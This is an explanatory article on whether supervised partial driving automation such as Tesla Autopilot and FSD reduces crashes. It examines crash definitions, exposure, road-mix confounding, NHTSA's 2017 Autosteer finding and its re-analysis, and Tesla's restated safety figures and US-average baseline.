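# Crash data on whether supervised partial automation improves road safety

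## What supervised partial automation is and how crash rates are measured

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time while a human driver supervises constantly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, reports that more than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered such a system as standard or optional equipment (IIHS, 2024). Carmakers, insurers and regulators disagree about whether it prevents crashes, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they count crashes and miles.

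### What the system does and what the driver does

The basic form of supervised partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane centring continually makes small steering corrections to keep the car in the middle of its lane. In Nissan's version, a radar in the front of the car measures the gap and a camera near the top of the windscreen detects the lane. Some newer systems also make turns, drive through roundabouts and stop at traffic lights.

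SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly known as J3016, classifies these systems by level. Level 0 means no driving automation. Level 1 automates either steering or speed, so adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1. Level 2, which the standard calls "partial automation", automates both under constant human supervision. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the entire driving task while it is on. A Level 3 system may still call on the human to take over, a Level 4 system needs no human fallback within set limits, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits. Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4, so their crash record can't be used to judge Level 2 systems, whose safety also depends on the supervising human.

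The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car. A car with a Level 2 system is at Level 0 whenever its owner drives by hand. The level also describes the intended division of roles, even when people don't follow it. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety data assembled for European regulators, applies the same reasoning to the company's most capable product. However well a system handles city traffic, it remains Level 2 if its design requires a person to supervise. Level 2 therefore includes systems of very different ability.

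According to a chart from SAE (2022), anyone using a Level 2 feature is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. The driver also decides whether conditions are suitable for switching the system on. Carmakers check attention with sensors in the steering wheel or a driver-facing camera, and the car gives escalating warnings when the driver's attention lapses. The duty to supervise applies to everyone, and Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla's fine print still requires the 93-year-old in the company's advertisement to watch the road.

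Crash avoidance features are distinct from partial automation, although the same car often has both. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), blind spot warning and lane departure prevention act only when a crash threatens. SAE leaves them out of its levels because a momentary intervention does not relieve the driver of any part of the driving task. According to IIHS, most people leave crash avoidance features on all the time, but they must switch partial automation on for each use and mostly do so only occasionally. Goodall (2024) writes in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* that a Tesla's AEB comes back on every time the car starts, and cites a survey of cars in for servicing in which 93% of 659 front crash prevention systems were on.

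Nearly every car with partial automation also has automatic emergency braking (AEB), which has a measurable safety benefit of its own. Anyone who compares such a car with an older one that has neither will attribute AEB's benefit to the automation.

### The main systems

Tesla has sold two supervised partial automation systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Autopilot, which dates from 2015, combined adaptive cruise control with a lane-centring function named Autosteer, and Tesla intended it for multi-lane roads with clear markings. The Model Y manual describes FSD as a system for any type of road, including residential streets, that attempts the whole trip to a destination (Tesla, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*). In January 2026 Tesla dropped Autosteer from new cars after nearly seven years as standard equipment (Electrek, 2026), so future data on Autopilot will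 describe an ageing group of cars. In Europe, Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany's transport ministry objected that the old name was misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

The other large systems began on highways. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads the company has mapped in detail. GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026) reports a fleet of nearly 750,000 vehicles and more than one billion miles of use. Ford's BlueCruise works hands-free on about 130,000 miles of controlled-access highway in the United States and Canada and uses a camera to track the driver's gaze. Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026) states that BlueCruise is neither a self-driving system nor a crash avoidance system. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist requires hands on the wheel,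 but version 2.1 permits hands-off driving on compatible highways.

The gap between Tesla and the rest may not last. Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* lists Ford, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Rivian and several others as developing supervised door-to-door driving. But most of the crash evidence is about systems already on the road, and some is about ten-year-old cars.

### Crashes divided by exposure

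A crash rate is a number of events divided by exposure, the amount of driving in which those events could have happened. Researchers usually count exposure in miles or in insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year). A count means little without exposure. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, publishes carmakers' crash reports on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, and warns there that one company may report more crashes than another simply because it has more vehicles covering many more miles.

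The numerator of a crash rate causes as much trouble as the denominator, because people define "crash" differently. The example below uses invented numbers for a group of cars that drives 100 million miles.

| What counts as a crash | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact | 600 | 6 |
| Reported to police | 200 | 2 |
| A vehicle towed away | 80 | 0.8 |
| An airbag deployed | 40 | 0.4 |
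| Someone killed | 1 | 0.01 |

All five rates describe the same driving. If a carmaker counts only airbag crashes among its own cars, at 0.4 per million miles, and compares that with a national rate of 2 police-reported crashes per million miles, its cars appear five times as safe as the average even if they crash exactly as often. The crash categories also don't nest as neatly as the table suggests, because a car can kill a pedestrian without setting off an airbag.

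The number of crashes counted as severe can depend heavily on the definition. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) assembled 2,450 incidents involving automated driving systems, the regulator's term for Levels 3 to 5. Jang found 1,052 severe incidents when the definition included any with a sufficiently serious injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Counting a tow only when the other party's vehicle was towed cut the total to 384, and ignoring tows altogether left 319. This is partly because operators of driverless fleets send a truck for any car that cannot resume driving by itself, whatever the damage. Privately owned Level 2 cars have no such recovery service, but their severe crash counts also depend on the definition used.

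Road type can distort a comparison even when both sides use the same definition. Highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets because they have no crossing traffic, few pedestrians and no parked cars. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cars have 1 crash per million miles on highways and 4 per million on city streets, and that a partial automation system changes neither rate.

| | Highway miles | City miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
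|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90 million | 10 million | 130 | 1.3 |
| System off | 40 million | 60 million | 280 | 2.8 |

The useless system seems to cut crashes by more than half. Standardisation corrects this by recalculating one group's crash rate as if it had driven the other group's mix of roads. With 40 million highway miles and 60 million city miles, the system-on group would also have had 280 crashes, so the apparent benefit disappears.

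Tesla's European submission reports that 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% of the miles people drove manually in Teslas with crash avoidance features. With the invented crash rates above, that difference alone would make a system with no effect look about 20% safer. Standardising by road type would correct for it, but driving conditions may still differ within each type, since highways include both quiet rural interstates and congested urban ones.

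### Rate ratios and chance

Researchers compare two crash rates by dividing the first by the second, which gives the rate ratio, or incidence rate ratio. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, 0.5 means the first is half the second, and 0.25 means the first is 75% lower than the second.

Crashes are partly a matter of luck, so a rate ratio from a limited number of them could easily have come out higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range that a procedure generates from the data, and across many repetitions of the study about 95% of such ranges would contain the true ratio. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of crashes in the two groups, and crashes occur independently, a standard approximation runs as follows:

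lower limit = ratio ÷ e^(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

upper limit = ratio × e^(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

If cars have 10 crashes with the system on and 20 with it off, over equal miles, the crash rate ratio is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 1.07. Because the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no benefit. With 100 crashes against 200, the ratio is still 0.5, but the interval narrows to between 0.39 and 0.64.

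The interval's width depends on the number of crashes, not the number of miles, which is why measuring rare events takes so much driving. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and with a comparison group so large that its own rate is practically certain, an observed halving of the rate would need at least 8 fatal crashes before the interval excluded 1, or 1.6 billion miles with the system on. A reduction of one fifth would need 78 fatal crashes, or nearly 10 billion miles. Tesla reports a worldwide total of over 6.5 billion miles for FSD across all the software versions it has released. If researchers count airbag crashes instead, at the invented rate of 40 per 100 million miles, they can detect the same one-fifth reduction in about 250 million miles, but they then have to assume that whatever prevents airbag crashes also prevents deaths.

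An unfair comparison can still produce a narrow interval. Given enough miles, the useless system in the road example would show a ratio of 0.46 with a very narrow interval around it.

### The causal question and two ways to approach it

The safety effect of supervised partial automation is the difference in crash risk between driving with the system on and driving with it off, for the same driver, car, road and weather. Nobody can observe the same trip both ways. An experiment that switched the system on and off at random would approximate this comparison, but the large crash datasets record what drivers chose to do. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how to measure the safety of AI systems in use, cites a checklist for such retrospective studies, under which the definitions of crashes and exposure should match and the comparison should account for geography,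 road type and operating conditions.

A use study compares driving with the system on to driving with it off, often in the same model of car. It addresses the causal question directly, but it needs a rule for classifying crashes that occur just after the driver takes over, and records of when the system was on, which usually only the manufacturer has. Its main weakness is selective engagement, because drivers use the system in some conditions and drive themselves in others. In a Nissan with ProPILOT Assist, setting the wipers to high cancels the steering assistance, so miles in the heaviest rain count as manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather or time of day. This bias will often make the system look safer than it is, though it could do the opposite if people turn the system on when they are tired. Habits also vary widely.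 Some owners use FSD for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), which leaves little manual driving by the same people to compare.

An equipment study compares cars that have the system with cars that lack it, and counts all their crashes whether or not the system was on. Drivers' choices about when to use the system do not bias this comparison, because the total includes both easy and difficult miles. However, including crashes that happen with the system off dilutes its measured effect. If the miles with the system on account for a tenth of a car's crashes, and the system prevents half of those, the total falls by only 5%. Distinguishing that drop from chance would take roughly 3,000 crashes in each group. Buyers who pay for the system may also differ from those who do not, and the option package that contains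 it may include other safety equipment, such as better headlights.

### The three bodies of data

Tesla's own figures come from data its cars send to the company, which records miles and collisions with the system on and off. These data suit use studies, but outsiders see only the totals Tesla releases.

NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires carmakers to report certain serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use at or shortly before impact. It does not require them to report miles driven, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

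Insurance claims and police records cover cars from many manufacturers. The Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims from insurers of 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. Neither insurance claims nor police records normally show whether the system was on, so researchers use them to compare cars that have the system with cars that don't.

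## Tesla's quarterly Autopilot figures, 2018 to 2025, and what re-analysis did to them

In May 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a tractor trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA investigated the system, identified no defect and closed the case in January 2017. The agency's closing document, *ODI Resume* (2017), briefly reported near the end that the rate of airbag crashes in Tesla's cars had dropped by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, Autopilot's lane-centring function. This finding was widely publicised.

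### The 40% finding and the missing miles

NHTSA studied 43,781 Model S and Model X cars of model years 2014 to 2016, all of which had Autopilot by the end of the period. Tesla released the system in October 2015, partly as a software update to cars already on the road, so many of them had covered some distance without it. The agency added up airbag crashes and miles before and after installation and compared the two rates. It counted every mile after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so drivers' choices about when to use it don't bias the comparison. However, anything else that changed at about the same time will look like an effect of Autosteer.

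NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileage. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis firm in Maryland, requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017. NHTSA refused, saying that release could harm Tesla competitively, but the government handed over the data in November 2018, after the firm sued. The firm then repeated the calculation from the original spreadsheet in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

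The totals give NHTSA's result. There were 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles after, or 1.33 and 0.81 crashes per million miles. The rate ratio is 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.79, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The problem is the mileage. Tesla supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it. For 5,714 cars the two readings were identical, which fixes the mileage at installation. For nearly all the others, the readings differed or at least one was missing.

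| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Apart | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the later one present | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Both missing | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

NHTSA treated unknown mileage as zero, so it counted 18 crashes in the period before Autosteer with no corresponding mileage. Leaving out those crashes reduces the fall in the crash rate from 39% to 22%, and the confidence interval, now 0.59 to 1.02, includes 1.

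The 8,881 cars whose two mileage readings differed drove about 59 million miles between those readings, and NHTSA counted those miles in neither period. If the cars drove all of them before Autosteer was installed, they crashed 1.6 times as often per mile after installation as before it, but if they drove all of them afterwards, they crashed only 0.23 times as often. The true ratio could be anywhere between these two figures.

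The crash rate can be calculated cleanly only for the 5,714 cars with identical readings, where it rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The interval around that ratio of 1.59 is wide, from 1.04 to 2.43. These cars were only 13% of the total, and Quality Control Systems Corp. did not know why some cars had better records than others. Its regression on these cars linked more miles to a lower chance of an airbag crash, which the company took as a possible sign that even these records were unreliable. Cars scrapped before they could receive Autopilot are absent from the data, which removes crashes from the earlier period and makes the increase look larger. Tesla also activated AEB and forward collision warning before Autosteer, so some of the earlier miles lacked their protection, which makes the increase look smaller.

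This dataset can't show whether Autosteer raised or lowered the crash rate. Some Teslas of the same model years never received Autopilot and could have served as a control group, but NHTSA had asked Tesla only about cars that had it. According to Quality Control Systems Corp., the agency was already calling its own assessment "cursory" by May 2018. When the re-analysis came out, NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing it "with interest".

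### What Tesla counts

Tesla began publishing quarterly crash figures in October 2018. According to Fox Business' *Tesla Autopilot drives better than humans, company stats reveal*, the first report gave one "accident or crash-like event" per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot engaged and one per 1.92 million miles without it. Tesla cited one crash per 492,000 miles for the United States as a whole. Fox Business explained the crash-like events as near misses. Tesla dropped the phrase in the next report. It probably covered very few events, since a later recalculation that excluded events without an airbag or restraint deployment raised the Autopilot figure only to 3.35 million miles.

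*Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Shows Little To No Improvement For 2023* (Kane, 2024) quotes Tesla's counting rules. Tesla's cars send the company their mileage with Autopilot on and off, and an alert after a crash. Tesla counts a crash if an airbag or other active restraint deployed, which in practice means nearly any crash at about 12 mph or above. It attributes the crash to Autopilot if the system was on at impact or had switched off less than five seconds earlier. Without the five-second rule, a crash would count as manual if the driver took over just before impact. NHTSA used a 15-second window when it examined individual Autopilot crashes for its 2017 report.

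Tesla counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and in more than 35% of Autopilot crashes another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind. The company presents its counting rules as conservative. Including rear impacts doesn't by itself bias the comparison, because Tesla also counts them for manual driving, but it will make any benefit look smaller if partial automation can do little to prevent them.

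Until early 2021 the reports divided Tesla driving into three groups. The report for the third quarter of 2019, which InsideEVs' *Tesla Car Safety Increased In Q3 2019 To Record Level* quotes, gave these distances per crash:

- 4.34 million miles with Autopilot engaged
- 2.70 million miles without Autopilot but with crash avoidance features
- 1.82 million miles with neither

From the second quarter of 2021 Tesla reported only two groups, with and without Autopilot.

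Tesla's headline comparison sets Autopilot against the US average, and in 2025 Tesla used it to claim that Autopilot was "10x" and later "9x" safer. The US average is based on police-recorded crashes, most of which set off no airbag. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) gives rates from a study that recorded about 3,500 American drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After adjustment for age, these drivers had 668 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles but only 27 with an airbag deployment, or one per 3.7 million miles. The airbag rate is based on about nine crashes, too few for it to replace the national average. Still, counting only airbag crashes lowered the rate by a factor of about 25, far more than the factor of nine that Tesla advertised.

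In its impact report for 2020, Tesla argued that the official figures make human drivers look safer than they are, because by some estimates police records miss as many as half of all crashes. But Tesla said the missing crashes were largely fender benders that nobody investigates, and its own count leaves out most of those too.

### The series from 2018 to 2025

The comparison between Teslas with Autopilot on and off is fairer, because the same definition of a crash applies to both. The table below uses only third quarters, to keep the season constant. The rates up to 2021 are Tesla's restated ones, as Goodall recorded them. Later figures come from Goodall and three press reports: Kane's *Tesla Safety Report Returns* (2023), Kothari's *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts* (2024), and Electrek's *Tesla’s Autopilot safety data is getting worse*.

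| Third quarter | Million miles per crash, Autopilot on | Million miles per crash, Autopilot off | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.35 | 1.92 | 0.57 |
| 2019 | 3.85 | 1.56 | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 5.10 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| 2021 | 5.52 | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| 2022 | 6.26 | 1.71 | 0.27 |
| 2023 | 5.8 | 1.52 | 0.26 |
| 2024 | 7.08 | 1.29 | 0.18 |
| 2025 | 6.36 | 0.993 | 0.16 |

Autopilot's apparent advantage over manual driving grew every year. Over the seven years, the distance between Autopilot crashes nearly doubled, while the distance between manual crashes fell by half. Worse driving is unlikely to explain a drop that large. If owners used Autopilot for more and more of their easy miles, the remaining manual miles would have become harder, and the manual crash rate would have risen without anyone driving worse. In 2025 Autopilot crashes became more frequent, but manual crashes increased even faster,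 so the rate ratio fell to its lowest value in the table.

The figures also vary by season. The distance between Autopilot crashes fell from 5.52 million miles in the third quarter of 2021 to 4.35 million in the fourth, and from 6.26 million to 4.85 million a year later. *Tesla Autopilot report shows improving safety record* quotes the company attributing the drops to reduced daylight and wintry weather, and advising readers to compare each quarter with the same quarter in earlier years. Worse conditions can apparently cut the distance between crashes by more than a fifth from one quarter to the next, so Autopilot's figures could look considerably better if drivers use it mainly in good conditions.

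Compared in the way Tesla recommends, Autopilot did worse in each of the first three quarters of 2025.

| Quarter | Million miles per Autopilot crash, 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.63 | 7.44 | −2.5% |
| Second | 6.88 | 6.69 | −2.8% |
| Third | 7.08 | 6.36 | −10% |

After the second of these reports, Electrek's *Tesla's own data confirms Autopilot safety regressed in 2025* (2025) concluded that there was "no doubt" about the regression. The numbers don't support that much confidence. Distinguishing a 2.8% change from chance would require close to 10,000 Autopilot crashes in each of the two quarters, or more than 60 billion miles per quarter at these rates. Tesla puts all manual driving by its US cars at a little over 30 billion miles a year. The third-quarter drop of 10% would require about 660 crashes in each quarter compared, or more than 4 billion Autopilot miles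 per quarter. That mileage is more plausible, but Tesla doesn't publish the actual figure.

The figures for manual driving changed even more strangely, rising from 955,000 miles per crash in the first quarter of 2024 to 1.45 million in the second, then falling from 1.51 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 963,000 in the second. At 30 billion miles a year, manually driven Teslas would have about 5,000 or more airbag crashes per quarter, so chance would move the rate by only about 3%. The season can't explain the 2025 drop either, since it came in spring. Either the mix of manual driving or Tesla's way of counting must have changed, but it is impossible to tell which from the published figures.

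### The restatement of January 2023

In January 2023, after about a year without reports, Tesla published new figures for every quarter since 2018. In an explanation quoted by Kane, the company said it had found events in which no airbag or restraint deployed, crashes it had counted more than once, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. It also revised the US average and stated that Autopilot's collision rates were "even lower than we previously reported".

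Goodall compared the new figures with the old ones, which the Internet Archive had preserved. The Autopilot rate fell by 3.6% on average, but changes in individual quarters ranged from a 10.8% reduction in the second quarter of 2020 to a 12.7% increase in the third quarter of 2019. Tesla's statement therefore holds for the average but not for every quarter.

The figures for driving without Autopilot changed most. Tesla merged its two older categories of manual driving, with and without crash avoidance features, and extended the merged category back to 2018. The merged crash rate should be an average of the two old rates, weighted by miles, so it has to fall between them. In eight of the 11 quarters that Goodall could check, it was at or above the higher of the two. In the first quarter of 2021, the old rates were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102.2 without them,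 and the merged rate was 101.6. An average that high would require Tesla owners to have driven about 99% of their manual miles with the features off, which is unlikely because automatic emergency braking turns back on at every start and few drivers disable such systems.

Goodall also calculated that in the first quarter of 2020, the most balanced quarter, manual miles without crash avoidance features would have to outnumber manual miles with them by 6.3 to 1. That ratio is doubtful because Goodall's earlier paper lists the original rates with the features for the first two quarters of 2020 in the opposite order. If the later paper transposed both manual categories for those quarters, the ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1. The oddity would remain, because in the other nine quarters the merged rate is never more than 1% below the higher of the two old rates.

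Goodall considered three explanations. Tesla can't have counted driving as "with features" only when every feature was active, because one feature works only below 10 mph and another only above 40 mph. Tesla may have used another threshold, such as a minimum number of active features, but outsiders can't check this. Or the merged group may leave out some of the crashes and miles with the features on. Goodall found some support for this third explanation in the old rates. The rate with features varied less from quarter to quarter, as one would expect of the larger group, yet it has almost no weight in the merged figure.

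Over those 11 quarters, the original figures put Autopilot's crash rate 43% below that of manual driving with crash avoidance features, and the restated figures put it 62% below. Tesla's explanation about duplicates and invalid records doesn't account for the difference. The Autopian's *Is Tesla Miscounting Crashes To Make Autopilot Seem Safer?* covered the analysis but included no response from Tesla. Goodall has disclosed that he has been a paid expert witness for plaintiffs suing Tesla, though anyone can check the arithmetic against the archived reports.

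### Adjusting for roads and drivers

Goodall's earlier paper used the original figures, from the third quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2021, to estimate how much of the 43% would remain if both groups had driven on the same roads. Tesla had not published how the miles were split between road types, so Goodall took the split from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Drivers in that study drove 93% of their Autopilot miles, but only 30% of their manual miles, on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways.

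To estimate how much safer freeways are, Goodall also used the naturalistic study of 3,500 drivers, which recorded 386 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, 2.01 times the freeway rate. Goodall assumed that the same ratio holds for Teslas, with Autopilot on or off, and standardised both groups to that study's road mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads.

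In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If *f* is its crash rate on freeways, the rate on other roads is 2.01 × *f*, and the calculation runs as follows:

23.9 = 0.93 × *f* + 0.07 × 2.01 × *f*, so *f* ≈ 22.3

adjusted rate = 0.28 × *f* + 0.72 × 2.01 × *f* ≈ 38.6

The manual rate barely changes, from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving already took place on nearly the national mix of roads. Autopilot's rate ratio for that quarter therefore rises from 0.49 to 0.78.

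Goodall next adjusted for driver age. In a 2018 survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers, and the youngest drivers have by far the highest crash rates. Reweighting to the ages of all US drivers raises Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. Goodall knew the ages of owners but not which of them used Autopilot, so the same increase applies to crash rates with and without Autopilot and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The adjustment would matter in a comparison with the general public, but Goodall could not make one because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

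| Average of 11 quarters, crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Manual, with crash avoidance features | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla reported | 27.6 | 48.7 | 0.57 |
| After adjusting for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | 0.90 |
| After adjusting for road type and age | about 49.5 | about 54.8 | 0.90 |

The advantage shrinks from 43% to 10%. Brad Templeton had reached a similar conclusion in *Forbes* in 2020, using national fatality rates to compare the roads.

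Goodall's adjusted crash rate for Autopilot was only about 2% below the rate for manual driving from 2018 to the end of 2019, but 19% below it from 2020 onwards. Autopilot may have improved, but owners may also have changed where they used it, and Goodall's adjustment would not capture that because it uses the early 2018 road mix throughout. The pandemic also altered traffic in the same period.

The result also depends heavily on the 2.01 ratio. If Goodall had used only the severe crashes in the naturalistic study, the ratio between road types would have been 1.83 and the adjusted rate ratio 0.85. Airbag crashes are closest to Tesla's stated definition, and they were slightly more common on freeways than elsewhere, at 29 versus 26 per 100 million miles. Using them would have given a rate ratio of 0.53, leaving Autopilot's advantage intact. The study had only about nine airbag crashes, so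 that comparison is mostly noise, and nobody has measured the road effect for the kind of crash Tesla counts. The 10% is a rough estimate, and Goodall couldn't calculate a confidence interval for it without Tesla's crash counts.

Goodall could not adjust for many other factors, including traffic density and weather. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare for an exit, both riskier than staying in lane, and Tesla's five-second rule attributes only some of the resulting crashes to Autopilot. These habits would make Autopilot look safer than it is, and could account for a remaining difference of 10%. The road mix came from a small group of cars, mostly around Boston, and some roads with a 55 mph limit are not freeways. Tesla has since given European regulators road-by-road mileage for FSD in 2025, but it can't replace the road mix Goodall borrowed for Autopilot because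 it covers a different system in a later period.

Tesla has replied to this kind of criticism only in general terms. In notes to its FSD report, launched in November 2025, Tesla warns that any adjustment of the data can introduce "inadvertent noise and bias". It also explains there how it now estimates separate US averages for highways and other roads, a distinction it never made in its quarterly Autopilot reports.

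## Tesla's comparison of FSD with the average American driver

In November 2025, Tesla reported 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD on, 7.3 times the 699,000 miles it gave for the US average, according to EV Insider (2025). Tesla counted the FSD collisions using sensors in its own cars but estimated the US average from federal statistics on a different kind of crash. Most of the criticism concerns that estimate.

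### What Tesla counts as a collision

Tesla took its definitions from the US rules on event data recorders, which store a few seconds of measurements around a crash. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines an event, in 49 C.F.R. § 563.5, as an occurrence that reaches the recorder's trigger threshold or deploys a non-reversible restraint, whichever comes first. The threshold is a change in speed of at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds.

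Tesla classifies these events as major or minor collisions. In a major collision, an airbag or another non-reversible restraint deploys, such as a seat-belt tensioner that must be replaced after firing. A minor collision reaches the speed threshold without setting off any restraint.

As with Autopilot, Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla says this "accounts for the time required for drivers to recognize potential hazards" and take over, as quoted in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025). Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the harshest critics of Tesla's report, but he approves of Tesla counting collisions regardless of who caused them.

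Tesla updated the figures in February 2026. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) lists the underlying counts. The first three rows cover North America.

| Driving | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with crash avoidance features | over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million |
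| Teslas driven manually, without those features | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
| All US vehicles | nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 8.0. Tesla was claiming a factor of nine by November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company.

### How Tesla builds the US average

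Tesla explains in notes to the report that it takes mileage from the Federal Highway Administration's annual total for all vehicles. It considered three federal sources for collisions. One samples all police-reported crashes, but about 72% of those in 2023 damaged only property, and another covers only fatal crashes. Tesla chose the third, the Crash Investigation Sampling System, as the closest match to its own major collisions.

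NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System draws on police reports from 57 sites around the country and includes a crash only if a tow truck removed at least one passenger vehicle. *Overview of the 2023 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (NHTSA, 2024) gives a national estimate of 2,555,023 such crashes. Tesla correctly counts the vehicles in these crashes rather than the crashes themselves, because the mileage is also per vehicle. An average of 699,000 miles per vehicle involved in a crash implies about 4.7 million vehicles, or 1.8 per crash. In another edition, NHTSA estimated 2,796,576 crashes, 9% more, so the result depends somewhat on which edition Tesla uses.

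These sources do not separate highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's data, and tow-away crashes say little about minor collisions. Tesla therefore fills in the missing US figures with ratios from its own manually driven cars:

US highway rate = US overall rate × (Tesla manual highway rate ÷ Tesla manual overall rate)

US minor rate = US major rate × (Tesla manual minor rate ÷ Tesla manual major rate)

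Neither step adds information about other makes of car. Each US figure is the rate for manually driven Teslas multiplied by the same constant, about 3.3, which is how many times as often the average US vehicle appears to crash. In February the constant was 2.2 million miles divided by 660,000. At launch, Koopman's highway figures were 5 million miles for manually driven Teslas with crash avoidance features and 1.5 million for the US average, which also gives 3.3.

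Tesla's two advertised results, "7x fewer major collisions" and "7x fewer minor collisions", depend on the same constant. If the constant is too high, both claims are too high by the same proportion, and so is the US average of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which Fortune (2026) used as a benchmark for Tesla's robotaxis. That average is based on the roughly three minor collisions that manually driven Teslas have for each major one.

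The highway split also assumes that Americans in general drive on the same mix of roads as Tesla owners. At launch, Tesla put the US average at 1.5 million miles per major collision on highways and 505,000 elsewhere. In the naturalistic study that Goodall used, only 28% of miles were on highways. If that share holds for the whole country, Tesla's two figures combine to one collision per 620,000 miles, not 699,000, and the US collision rates by road type are about 13% too high.

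Tesla's baseline has 2.97 times as many collisions per mile off the highway as on it, while NHTSA reports that death rates are 1.92 times higher on rural roads than on urban ones. These figures are compatible, because rural roads are not the same as highways, and higher speeds can make deaths per mile high even where crashes per mile are low. Koopman, however, sees a larger problem here and multiplies the two ratios to get a discrepancy of 5.7. Koopman's complaint that the November report defined "highway" too vaguely is better founded, since an interstate and a rural state route carry very different risks. Tesla defined highways as limited-access roads in its later European submission.

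### The road mix in the headline

In Koopman's launch figures, FSD travels 8.9 million highway miles per crash and the average driver 1.5 million, an advantage of 5.9 times. Tesla claimed a factor of five for other roads. The overall figure of 7.3 is higher than both, which is possible only because FSD and the average driver use different mixes of roads. If both drove the same mix, the advantage would be between five and six times.

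According to Motorhead, non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in the November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 report. At the launch rates, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 8%, so the overall rate could rise without the software becoming less safe.

### Airbag crashes against tow-away crashes

The largest distortion, which also affected Tesla's Autopilot claims, is that the company counts a broader category of crashes for other cars than for its own. In this comparison, it counts Tesla crashes only if a restraint, such as an airbag, deployed, but counts other crashes if they ended with a tow. The US total also includes every vehicle in the sampled crashes, so a driver whose car was only scratched is counted as having had a "major collision" if the other car was towed.

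In May 2026 Reuters published an examination of Tesla's method, based on reviews by 11 traffic safety researchers. Tesla had claimed that its cars go ten times as far between crashes as the average driver when FSD or Autopilot is on. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, repeated the comparison with the same federal data, using airbag crashes for both Teslas and the average driver. He found that Teslas go about three times as far. Two other researchers checked his calculation and agreed with it.

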